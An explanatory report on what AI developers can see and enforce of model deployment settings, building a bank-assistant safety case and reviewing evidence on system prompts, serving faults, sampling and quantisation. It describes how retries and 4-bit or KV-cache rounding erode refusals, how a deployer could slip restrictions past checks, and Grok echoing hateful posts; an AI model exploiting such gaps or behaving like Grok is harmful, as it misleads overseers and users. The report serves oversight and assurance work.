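# What AI developers can see of how their models are deployed: own APIs, cloud platforms and self-hosted weights

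## What is a deployment configuration, and why does a safety argument depend on it?

A deployment configuration is everything besides the user's message that shapes a language model's output: the model version, its numerical precision, the standing instructions it receives, the sampling settings, the filters and the tools. The developer, which trained the model, seldom chooses all of these. The deployer, which builds a product on the model, chooses many of them, and a third company may run the machines. The developer tests the model before release, and every test uses a particular configuration. A claim that the model is safe in use therefore depends on the model running as it did in the tests, though this condition is often unwritten. Whether the developer can check it depends largely on who operates the machines.

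### From a message to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its fixed vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems respond differently to the same request, describes how a model's answer is produced in a loop. The model takes in its whole context, which includes the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far and any earlier tool results, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token and appends it to the context, and the loop starts again.

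Each token a model chooses becomes part of the context for the next, so one different token early on can change everything after it. If the system has tools, it can end up taking a different action. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support system receives the same message in two runs, and it checks the account in one but recommends escalation to a human in the other.

The temperature, written $T$, enters where scores become probabilities. For scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and any $T$ above zero, the probability of token $i$ is

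$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a bank does not guarantee the return on a fund, and a customer asks the bank's assistant whether it does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model's vocabulary has only three tokens.

| First token of the answer | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
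| Perhaps | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

The model and its scores are the same in both columns. Dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles the gaps between them, which concentrates the probability on the highest one. In a thousand such conversations, the bank should expect about 16 answers that begin with "Yes" at the lower temperature and about 90 at the higher one.

A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The decoder keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the others and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.5, "No" and "Perhaps" together reach 0.984, so "Yes" is discarded and the customer can never receive it. At a temperature of 1, the same two tokens reach only 0.910, so "Yes" stays in, with a probability of 9%. A developer that tested each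 setting separately would miss this, so a tested range has to cover combinations. The developer also cannot assume that customers will use a customary temperature, because people typically find a good one by ad hoc experiment on their own application, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

### The parts of a configuration

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and a developer releases many versions of them. Anthropic accepts dated identifiers for its Claude models, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, and also shorter names without a date. A deployer that trains the model further on its own data produces new weights, even if it keeps the same model name.

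Numerical precision is the number of bits the machine uses to store and multiply the model's weights. An operator can save memory by rounding 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits, but the rounding shifts the model's token scores. Hydari and Iqbal list precision and the mix of requests the operator processes together in one batch among the causes that can alter token probabilities before sampling. This is one reason even a temperature of zero, at which the decoder in effect always takes the top token, does not guarantee the same answer twice. Anthropic warns in its API documentation that results at that setting "will not be fully deterministic".

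The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's messages, such as the assistant's role, the subjects it should avoid and the tone it should take. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a deployer using that model can also add instructions partway through a conversation, and a beta feature lets it define new tools then too. Anyone who inspected only the start of the conversation would miss these additions.

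Temperature and top-p are the best-known sampling settings, but deployers can no longer set them freely on several recent models. A request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets either one can fail with an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A user of OpenAI's GPT-5 models posted a similar error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, showing that the service rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. However, GPT-5.2 accepts both settings when its reasoning is off, according to a table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

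Other settings have become important, such as Anthropic's "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Its default fell from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Claude Opus 5.5. A deployer that had never touched the setting and changed only the model's name also lowered its effort level, so a configuration includes defaults as well as explicit choices.

Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Some belong to the developer. For example, Anthropic runs safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity on Claude Opus 5.5, and its API returns a refusal when it declines a request. Others belong to the deployer, such as a bank's program that checks outgoing text for account numbers. Neither kind is part of the weights, so a copy of the weights doesn't include the filters.

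Tools are functions that the model can call, for example to search the web or look up an order. The model writes a request in a set format, and other software carries it out. Anthropic distinguishes server tools, which it runs itself, from client tools, which the deployer runs. For a client tool, the API receives a name, a description and an input format, but not the tool's code. A tool named "get_balance" might look up a balance or execute any script the model passes to it, and someone reading the tool list could not be sure which.

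### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The definition it adopts requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what counts as safe enough, such as a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. The scope describes the system, its deployment (including who has access and which safeguards operate) and the assumptions under which the case holds. In the paper's sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected gains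 from better prompting and surrounding software. If the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that critics think they can give false assurance. One obvious way for this to happen is that a case relies on an assumption nobody wrote down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Ten of them scored 10% or less on stating the assumptions that their assurance measures against loss of control depend on. Those grades are for company-wide policies, so an unpublished safety case for a particular model might do better.

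Engineers can write arguments of this type compactly as an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption about what the surroundings supply with a guarantee about what the component does if they supply it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this form to an AI agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A run breaches the contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. The agent can therefore pay out far too much without breaching the contract if the policy service sends it false limits.

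Guarantees in ordinary product announcements can also depend on assumptions. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on a list of platforms, but that the watermark might be missing if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) to a non-default value. The watermark guarantee therefore assumes, among other things, that the request uses default sampling settings.

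Now take a bank that builds an assistant for its customers on a developer's model. The developer wants to argue that the assistant will not disclose one customer's data to another and will not recommend investments, except at some very low rate that its tests have measured. The argument needs five things:

- **A1.** The weights are the tested ones. A copy that someone has trained further fails this condition, and so does a copy rounded to fewer bits, since its numbers are no longer those that the developer tested.
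- **A2.** The system prompt contains the tested restrictions, which forbid investment recommendations and any discussion of other people's accounts.
- **A3.** The sampling settings stay in the tested range, because the measured failure rate applies only there.
- **A4.** The output filter runs on every request and catches disclosures that the model makes in spite of its instructions.
- **A5.** The tool list excludes code execution. With that tool, a malicious message could lead the assistant to run a program that copies customer records, and the records might never pass through the filtered text.

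Write $G$ for the guarantee, and the safety argument becomes

$$(A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4 \land A_5) \Rightarrow G$$

If one assumption fails, the implication is still true, but the developer can no longer use it to conclude $G$. The bank's assistant may well continue to behave properly, but the developer has lost its reason for claiming that it will.

The wording of the assumptions also matters, because a deployment can meet them literally and still defeat their purpose. A system prompt can contain every tested restriction and end with a sentence that cancels them. A filter can run on every request with its threshold set so high that it blocks nothing. A tool list can have no entry named for code execution but include a tool called "get_balance" that executes scripts. A careful developer would tighten A2, A4 and A5 to rule out these cases, but each stricter assumption gives somebody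 more to check.

Laboratory testing supports the implication, but it cannot show that the five assumptions are true at the bank. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a work on binding commitments for AI agents, makes the same distinction between a proof about a model of a system and the world in which the system runs. For example, a record that a payment stayed within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. The work then raises the question of how the parties can establish their assumptions for an actual deployment and, for those they cannot establish, who accepts them, who takes responsibility and what happens if they fail.

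One answer is for one party to guarantee what another party's argument assumes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends explicit contracts between components, partly so that engineers can work out whether the components' properties together meet the requirement on the whole system. The bank could promise A2 and A4 to the developer in this way, and the operator could promise A1. A promise gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but the developer can't use it to check which system prompt is running at a given time.

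### Seen, recorded, proved, enforced

People often call a deployment "monitored" or "verified" without saying which of four different things they mean. In the case of A3, for example, the developer might have tested temperatures up to 0.5.

A setting is *seen* if someone can access its value while the machine processes the request. The operator's software has to read the temperature to compute the answer, so the operator can see it, but the developer may not be able to if it is another company. A setting is *recorded* if its value is kept in a log, and it can be seen without being recorded. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, for example, the machine processes the text, but the operator keeps no prompts or outputs afterwards, apart from stated exceptions.

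A setting is *proved to a third party* if an outsider can verify it without trusting the people who ran the system. An ordinary log is not such proof, because whoever keeps it can usually edit it. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, is an attempt at such proof. Finally, a setting is *enforced* if the system will not run with any other value. Claude Haiku 5.5 comes close to this for temperature when it rejects the parameter. Tool settings can also be enforced. Since October 2026, an administrator at an Anthropic customer can switch off the tool that fetches web pages, and any request that includes the tool then fails.

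None of the four can replace the others. The bank's log might accurately show that the temperature was 0.9 on Tuesday, but the customers would already have received their answers. A proof might establish that the wrong configuration ran. Software that caps the temperature at 0.5 would enforce A3 without anyone monitoring it, but the developer would still have to trust the bank that the cap exists. A4 is harder because it concerns every request, and even a log of a million filtered answers cannot rule out an unfiltered one that was never logged. A design in which answers can reach the customer only through the filter would rule that out, provided that someone can show the developer that the bank uses it.

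Who can see, record, prove or enforce a setting depends first on who operates the model. The developer may run it on machines it operates and sell access through its own API. A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock may run it for the cloud company's customers. Or the deployer may self-host the model, running published or licensed weights on machines it controls. The seller's name does not always identify the operator. Since October 2026, Google Cloud customers have been able to choose between a version of Claude that Google manages and one that Anthropic operates.

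## Do these settings change behaviour enough to matter for safety?

The bank's five assumptions are worth checking only if the model behaves differently when they are false. Some configuration changes clearly affect behaviour. A few lines in a system prompt apparently led xAI's chatbot Grok to praise Hitler in public, and some ways of rounding a small model's weights remove most of its refusals. Rounding to 8 bits, however, has had little measurable effect on refusal rates. The evidence on system prompts comes from real incidents with no error rates, while the evidence on sampling and precision comes from controlled tests of small open models.

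### Grok's system prompt

xAI develops Grok and also runs it as a bot on the social network X, where it answers users in public posts. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) lists exchanges about baseball, video games and a streaming service's name. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received an answer about attacks on white farmers.

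xAI explained the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it had bypassed the company's code review. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

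Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reports that one reply drew attention to a user's Jewish surname and invoked Hitler approvingly. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot added outdated instructions late on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, removing or changing one part at a time to find the cause, and blamed three instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok echo hateful posts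 in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

A reviewer could easily have approved the second and third instructions. They caused harm when the surrounding posts were hateful, so a developer that tested the prompt only on polite questions could have missed the problem.

By then, outsiders could read a version of Grok's prompt on GitHub. It included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated, as Fortune (2025) reported that day. xAI removed the second instruction on the evening of 8 July, according to The Decoder, but later that week it blamed the other three lines. Anyone relying on the GitHub page would have missed the line about offending people, which did not appear anywhere in the published history, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy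 won't reveal its system prompt*.

Willison noted that xAI updated the page by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. Automatic publication would keep the public copy in step with the prompt file, but that file may be only part of what the model receives. xAI said that the harmful lines in July came in through other code. Developers can also deliberately omit parts of the prompts they publish. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic published prompts for its Claude apps but not for its API, and that the published text left out the descriptions of some tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published nothing comparable for their frontier systems at the time.

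The explanation for July is based on xAI's own tests. Elon Musk had announced an improved Grok a few days earlier, so an outsider can't rule out that another change contributed. The May case is simpler, because xAI blamed a single edit and the strange replies stopped soon after. In both cases xAI was both developer and deployer and had full access to the prompt, yet it still ran instructions it had not meant to.

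### Faults in the serving software

A model's behaviour can change for reasons that reading its system prompt would not reveal. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude's answers without any change to the prompts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

From 5 August, one fault sent some ordinary short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version with a million-token context. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sharply increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of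 the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Another fault came from a misconfiguration on some of the servers behind Anthropic's own API. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer.

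The fault in token selection took longest to understand. Claude's software computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in the fast approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it on two other models, and then switched to an exact method.

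In the bank example, at a temperature of 0.5, the assistant's answer began with "No" 86.7% of the time and "Yes" 1.6% of the time. If such a fault made the decoder lose "No" and rescale the probabilities of the other two tokens, "Yes" would rise to 11.9%, even with the same weights, system prompt and temperature as in the tests. A developer could confirm A1, A2 and A3 as written and still be wrong about the failure rate, because its estimate also depends on the serving software working as it did in testing.

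The second and third faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so Anthropic would have learned little about one platform by checking another. Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before it releases changes, and it tries the changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Its privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

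The postmortem covers answer quality and gives no refusal rates, so it doesn't show that Claude became less safe. It shows that the machines can differ from the tested configuration for weeks without the developer understanding why.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

Earlier research had shown that changing the decoding settings alone could get safety-trained open models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. He gave 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or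 full compliance.

For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label. For Llama, the share of requests whose labels differed among the five answers at a single temperature rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling, since the two judge models Larsen used agreed on only 89% of the answers they both labelled.

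However, the average rate of full compliance did not rise with temperature, and it was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful, which would make the low rate less reassuring.

For a safety argument, the instability may matter more than the average. Suppose a model complies with a particular request with probability $p$ each time, and a user sends it $n$ times. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one compliant answer is

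$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and a hundred attempts, this comes to 63%. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the request helps the user much less. Someone who keeps trying could therefore have very different odds of success against two deployments with the same average failure rate. Larsen did not test such an attacker, and the most unstable requests in his set were for copyrighted text, where the harm from complying is debatable.

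### Precision

Quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to fewer bits, has produced the largest and most contradictory measured effects. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, built from six small models. Eleven of them used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample data to choose the rounded 4-bit values. In seven of those eleven, the model's general quality scores held up while its refusal rate fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose, so a deployer that checked only quality would have approved it.

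Milder rounding had much less effect. With the formats of 5 bits and above, refusal rates stayed within 3 percentage points of the original model's when a language model judged the answers. The same was true of Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, although one of the six Q4_K_M versions still failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports a more careful test of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the main analyses fixed in advance. In one setting, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for the model and measured how often it went on to produce harmful content. Qwen2.5-3B did so 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% of the time at 4 bits. In the other setting, the models received jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around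 safety training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting. After correction for multiple tests, none of the three models showed a significant change at 8 bits.

Kaya then tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect, by replacing the actual rounding errors with shuffled or random ones of equal size. The average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors pushed behaviour the other way. So the effect depends on the specific errors in a given file, and a developer who knows only that a model runs "at 4 bits" can't tell whether it has become more or less likely to refuse.

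Knowing which quantisation method was used isn't enough to predict how a model's safety behaviour will change. Llama 3.2 3B rounded with GPTQ refused 21 points less often in Kadadekar's tests, but complied 5 points less often in Kaya's. The two used different prompts and software, which may explain the conflict. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev et al., 2025) compared 66 quantised versions and found no method consistently safest, according to Kaya's summary.

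An operator can also round numbers that are not weights. As a model works through a context, it stores intermediate results for each token in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates on 320 harmful requests when the operator rounds only this cache:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
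|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

The averages barely change at 8 or 4 bits, but responses to some individual requests do. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B complied with about 22 of the 166 requests it had refused before, and refused about 15 that it had answered. At 2 bits, refusals collapse in all four models. The weights are identical in every column, so a developer who confirmed that the weights file matched the tested one would still not know this setting.

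Rounding often changes behaviour less than the choice of model does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on harmful medical requests. At 16 bits, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider spread than any change that rounding caused. However, two of the five refused substantially fewer requests at 4 bits than at 16 bits.

### Which assumptions matter most

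A2 deserves the most attention in a deployment like the bank's, because anyone with access can change a system prompt in seconds, and the Grok incidents show the effect on a live service. The evidence for this ranking is two incidents at one company, and nobody has published how often Grok misbehaved under each prompt.

A1 comes next. The experiments justify its strictness about 4-bit copies but give less reason to worry about 8-bit ones. It needs to cover the precision of the KV cache as well as the weights. A deployer that trains the weights further can break A1 more thoroughly than one that rounds them. A3 seems to matter more for users who can retry than for the average answer. Because of the token-selection fault, checking the temperature alone is not enough.

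There is little evidence for A4 and A5. xAI gave one example of a tool changing answers in July 2025, when it explained some further odd replies from Grok. Grok had searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and it had looked up what Musk or xAI thought when asked for its opinion (Willison, 2025). xAI responded by changing the prompt. None of the experiments above switched off an output filter or gave a model a code-execution tool, so the case for both assumptions rests mainly on reasoning about what could go wrong.

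Larsen and Kaya tested whether small open models refuse harmful requests, but the bank wants to know whether a much larger commercial model will keep one customer's data from another and avoid recommending investments. A change in precision or temperature might affect those behaviours more than it affects refusals, less, or not at all.

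## What can a developer see when it serves the model itself?

A developer that serves the model through its own API can see most of the bank's deployment configuration, because the configuration arrives with each request. It cannot see the bank's output filter or the code behind the bank's tools, which stay on the bank's machines. How much it can look up a week later depends on the retention terms it has agreed with the bank.

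### One request from the bank's assistant

A customer asks in the bank's app whether the return on a fund is certain. The app passes the question to the bank's server, which sends it to the developer in a request. If the developer is Anthropic, the request names a model and contains the conversation as a list of messages. The system prompt goes in a separate "system" field, according to Anthropic's API reference. Anthropic's reference for its Ruby library also lists fields for the tool definitions, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode and the region where the model should run.

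The bank's server normally resends the system prompt, the tool definitions and all the earlier messages with every request. Since November 2026, a beta feature has let Anthropic hold the conversation on its own servers for a short time, so the bank sends only what is new. Either way, the developer has the full context whenever the model runs, because the model can only follow instructions in its context. The bank therefore can't hide its standing instructions from a developer that operates the model. But it could move them from the "system" field into the first user message, where a check of that field alone would miss them.

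Suppose the customer asks for a balance and the model calls the "get_balance" tool. The API returns the call to the bank, whose server runs the code and sends the result back in a second request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the same division of work. The developer sees the call and the result, but not what the bank's server does in between. Someone reading the calls would notice if the model passed a script to "get_balance", even though the tool list looked harmless. But if the tool took an ordinary account number and also copied the customer's records to another machine, neither request would show the copying.

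The bank's output filter is harder to observe. The developer sends the answer, the bank's software checks it for account numbers, and the developer never receives the result. The next request includes the earlier answers, so if the bank sends back the version the customer saw, a developer that kept its original could compare the two. The developer would learn nothing this way about the last answer in a conversation, or about any answer if the bank always sends back the original.

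Some of Anthropic's own products can connect to the customer's filter. Its "inference hooks", out of beta since October 2026, hold each prompt from an enterprise customer's staff until the customer's security server allows or denies it. Anthropic therefore receives the decision but not the rules behind it. The hooks check prompts in the Claude apps and Claude Code, so they would not establish A4, which concerns answers sent through the bank's own app.

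The developer also doesn't know which customer is asking, because the request comes from the bank's server. In its guidance for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI asks deployers that serve individual users to send a stable "safety identifier" with each request, in a form that protects the user's privacy. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a company that runs a platform or resells access indicate which of its customers a request is for. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without cutting off the whole company.

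Such labels would help developers spot the repeated attempts that Larsen's results give reason to worry about. Without the labels, one person who sends a harmful request a hundred times can look like a hundred people who each sent it once. However, the deployer assigns the labels, and the developer can't easily tell whether two of them belong to the same person.

### Processing, storing and reading

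The developer's machines must process the bank's request in memory to compute an answer. The developer may also store the request in a log, and an employee may later read that log. Retention terms mostly restrict this storage and reading.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to the November 2026 version of its data controls. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier output.

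Customers can apply for one of two stricter arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of these logs, but OpenAI may still store it elsewhere. For example, the Responses API, which a deployer must use for GPT-6 Astra to call tools, saves responses for at least 30 days unless the deployer turns storage off. Zero data retention also keeps content out of the logs and turns off that storage regardless of what the request specifies, though some services, including file storage and fine-tuning, can still keep data. In return for either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

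OpenAI can also withdraw a model from these arrangements for a particular customer, after written notice, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under the resulting terms, called Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may review it. (Another option, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, keeps encrypted content but excludes it from human review unless the law requires one.) For a text request that the bank sends through the Responses API, the main arrangements leave the following:

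| Arrangement | Prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Copy saved by the Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, for up to 30 days | At least 30 days, unless the bank turns storage off |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No | At least 30 days, unless the bank turns storage off |
| Zero data retention | No | No |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged content for human review | Same as under the customer's existing arrangement |

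OpenAI scans customers' images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier detects a suspected case, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under ZDR, which normally stores nothing. Its software therefore examines images and files under every arrangement.

In principle, then, a developer with a ZDR customer could check every system prompt for the tested restrictions while processing each request, but it could not go back to those requests later. If a researcher discovered a phrase that gets the bank's assistant to ignore its instructions, the developer could watch for new attempts but could not find out who had already used the phrase, as it could with 30 days of logs.

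Some of Anthropic's rules are different. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, although it also calls 30-day retention "standard". Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for a group of "Covered Models", which includes Claude Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises otherwise. If a customer without retention sends a request to Claude Fable 5, the API rejects it. A bank that moved its assistant from Claude Opus 5.5 under ZDR to Fable 5.2 would usually have to accept retention for that part of its account. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even for a ZDR customer.

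Anthropic's *Access Transparency* service adds an entry to an eligible customer's activity feed each time an employee views the customer's stored data. Anthropic does not count automated safety processing as access, so an empty feed doesn't mean that no software examined the customer's conversations. A signed log, still in beta, lets the customer verify the entries independently of the systems that serve Claude. The signature helps the customer detect tampering with an entry, but not views that Anthropic's tools failed to record.

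### Enforcing a setting instead of watching it

A developer doesn't need to monitor a setting that its API rejects. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, deployers must leave out temperature and top-p unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Reasoning can't be switched off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so deployers can never set either parameter on those models. They can set both on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off.

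Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. According to its Ruby reference, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support setting top-p. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a user who went through the migration guide for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that non-default temperatures also cause an error. In August 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the message functions of its Python library. However, a bank that still uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 can choose its own values.

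The bank can't break A3 by raising the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, provided that the developer tested the model at the settings it now serves. The developer could still change those settings, and a serving fault could alter the choice of tokens, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. The bank can still change the reasoning effort, which OpenAI lets deployers do even partway through a conversation. If the developer tested only medium effort, A3 must cover effort too, and the developer must either check the effort level in each request or reject levels other than medium.

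Anthropic enforces a narrower condition on Claude Fable 5.2. The model returns its reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the bank's software can send back in later requests. Anthropic's API returns an error if the software has changed the system prompt, the tool list or a message that came before such a block. The check only compares a conversation with its own earlier contents, so the bank would get an error if it deleted a restriction halfway through and then sent back a block that came after that restriction, but not if it left the restriction out from the start.

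A developer could enforce A2 more directly by storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the bank's tested system prompt and rejecting any request whose prompt has a different hash. Inserting the customer's name or the date would change the hash, so the bank would have to put those details elsewhere. The developer would also need a rule for instructions added later in the conversation.

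### Claude through an AWS account

The bank might buy access from a cloud company and still send its requests to the developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced in May 2026 that its customers could use Claude Platform on AWS. The bank signs in with its AWS credentials and pays through its AWS bill, but Anthropic runs the model.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the bank's request goes to an AWS gateway, which obtains a signed token for the caller and forwards the request to Anthropic. Anthropic is the data processor for the prompts and outputs, while AWS processes billing and identity information. CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, can record that the bank made a request if the bank turns on that type of logging. Anthropic applies the same retention policy as on its own API, and ZDR is available on request. So Anthropic has the same view of A1 to A5 as if the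 bank had bought access from it directly.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the model and processes the data. The bank can use Claude Fable 5.2 on either service and pays AWS either way, but its system prompt goes to Anthropic only on Claude Platform on AWS.

A developer can also see requests when its service runs on another company's hardware. In May, AWS told customers that the new service would process their data outside AWS's security boundary. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store the data. Anthropic still operates the service, so it can see the requests.

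### Scoring the bank's five assumptions

The table applies to any service on which the developer operates the model, whichever company sends the bill.

| Assumption | Can the developer see it? | Can it keep a record? | Can it enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: tested weights and precision | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from serving faults |
| A2: tested restrictions in the system prompt | Yes, in every request | Yes with ordinary logs, no under ZDR | Possibly, by rejecting unapproved prompts |
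| A3: tested sampling settings | Yes | Yes, since they are not prompts or outputs | Yes, by refusing other values |
| A4: the bank's output filter on every answer | No | No | No, while the bank runs the filter |
| A5: no code execution among the tools | Only the tool list, the calls and the returned results | Yes with ordinary logs, no under ZDR | For tools the developer runs, but not for the bank's own |

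The developer can be most confident about A1, because it loads the weights itself. It also knows if the bank fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, or if its own engineers start rounding the weights or the KV cache to save memory. However, a customer or regulator would have to trust the developer's account of which version ran, as well as its records of the other assumptions.

For A2, a person or another model has to judge the whole prompt, because searching it for the tested sentences is not enough. Under ZDR, software has to make this judgment while the request is in memory.

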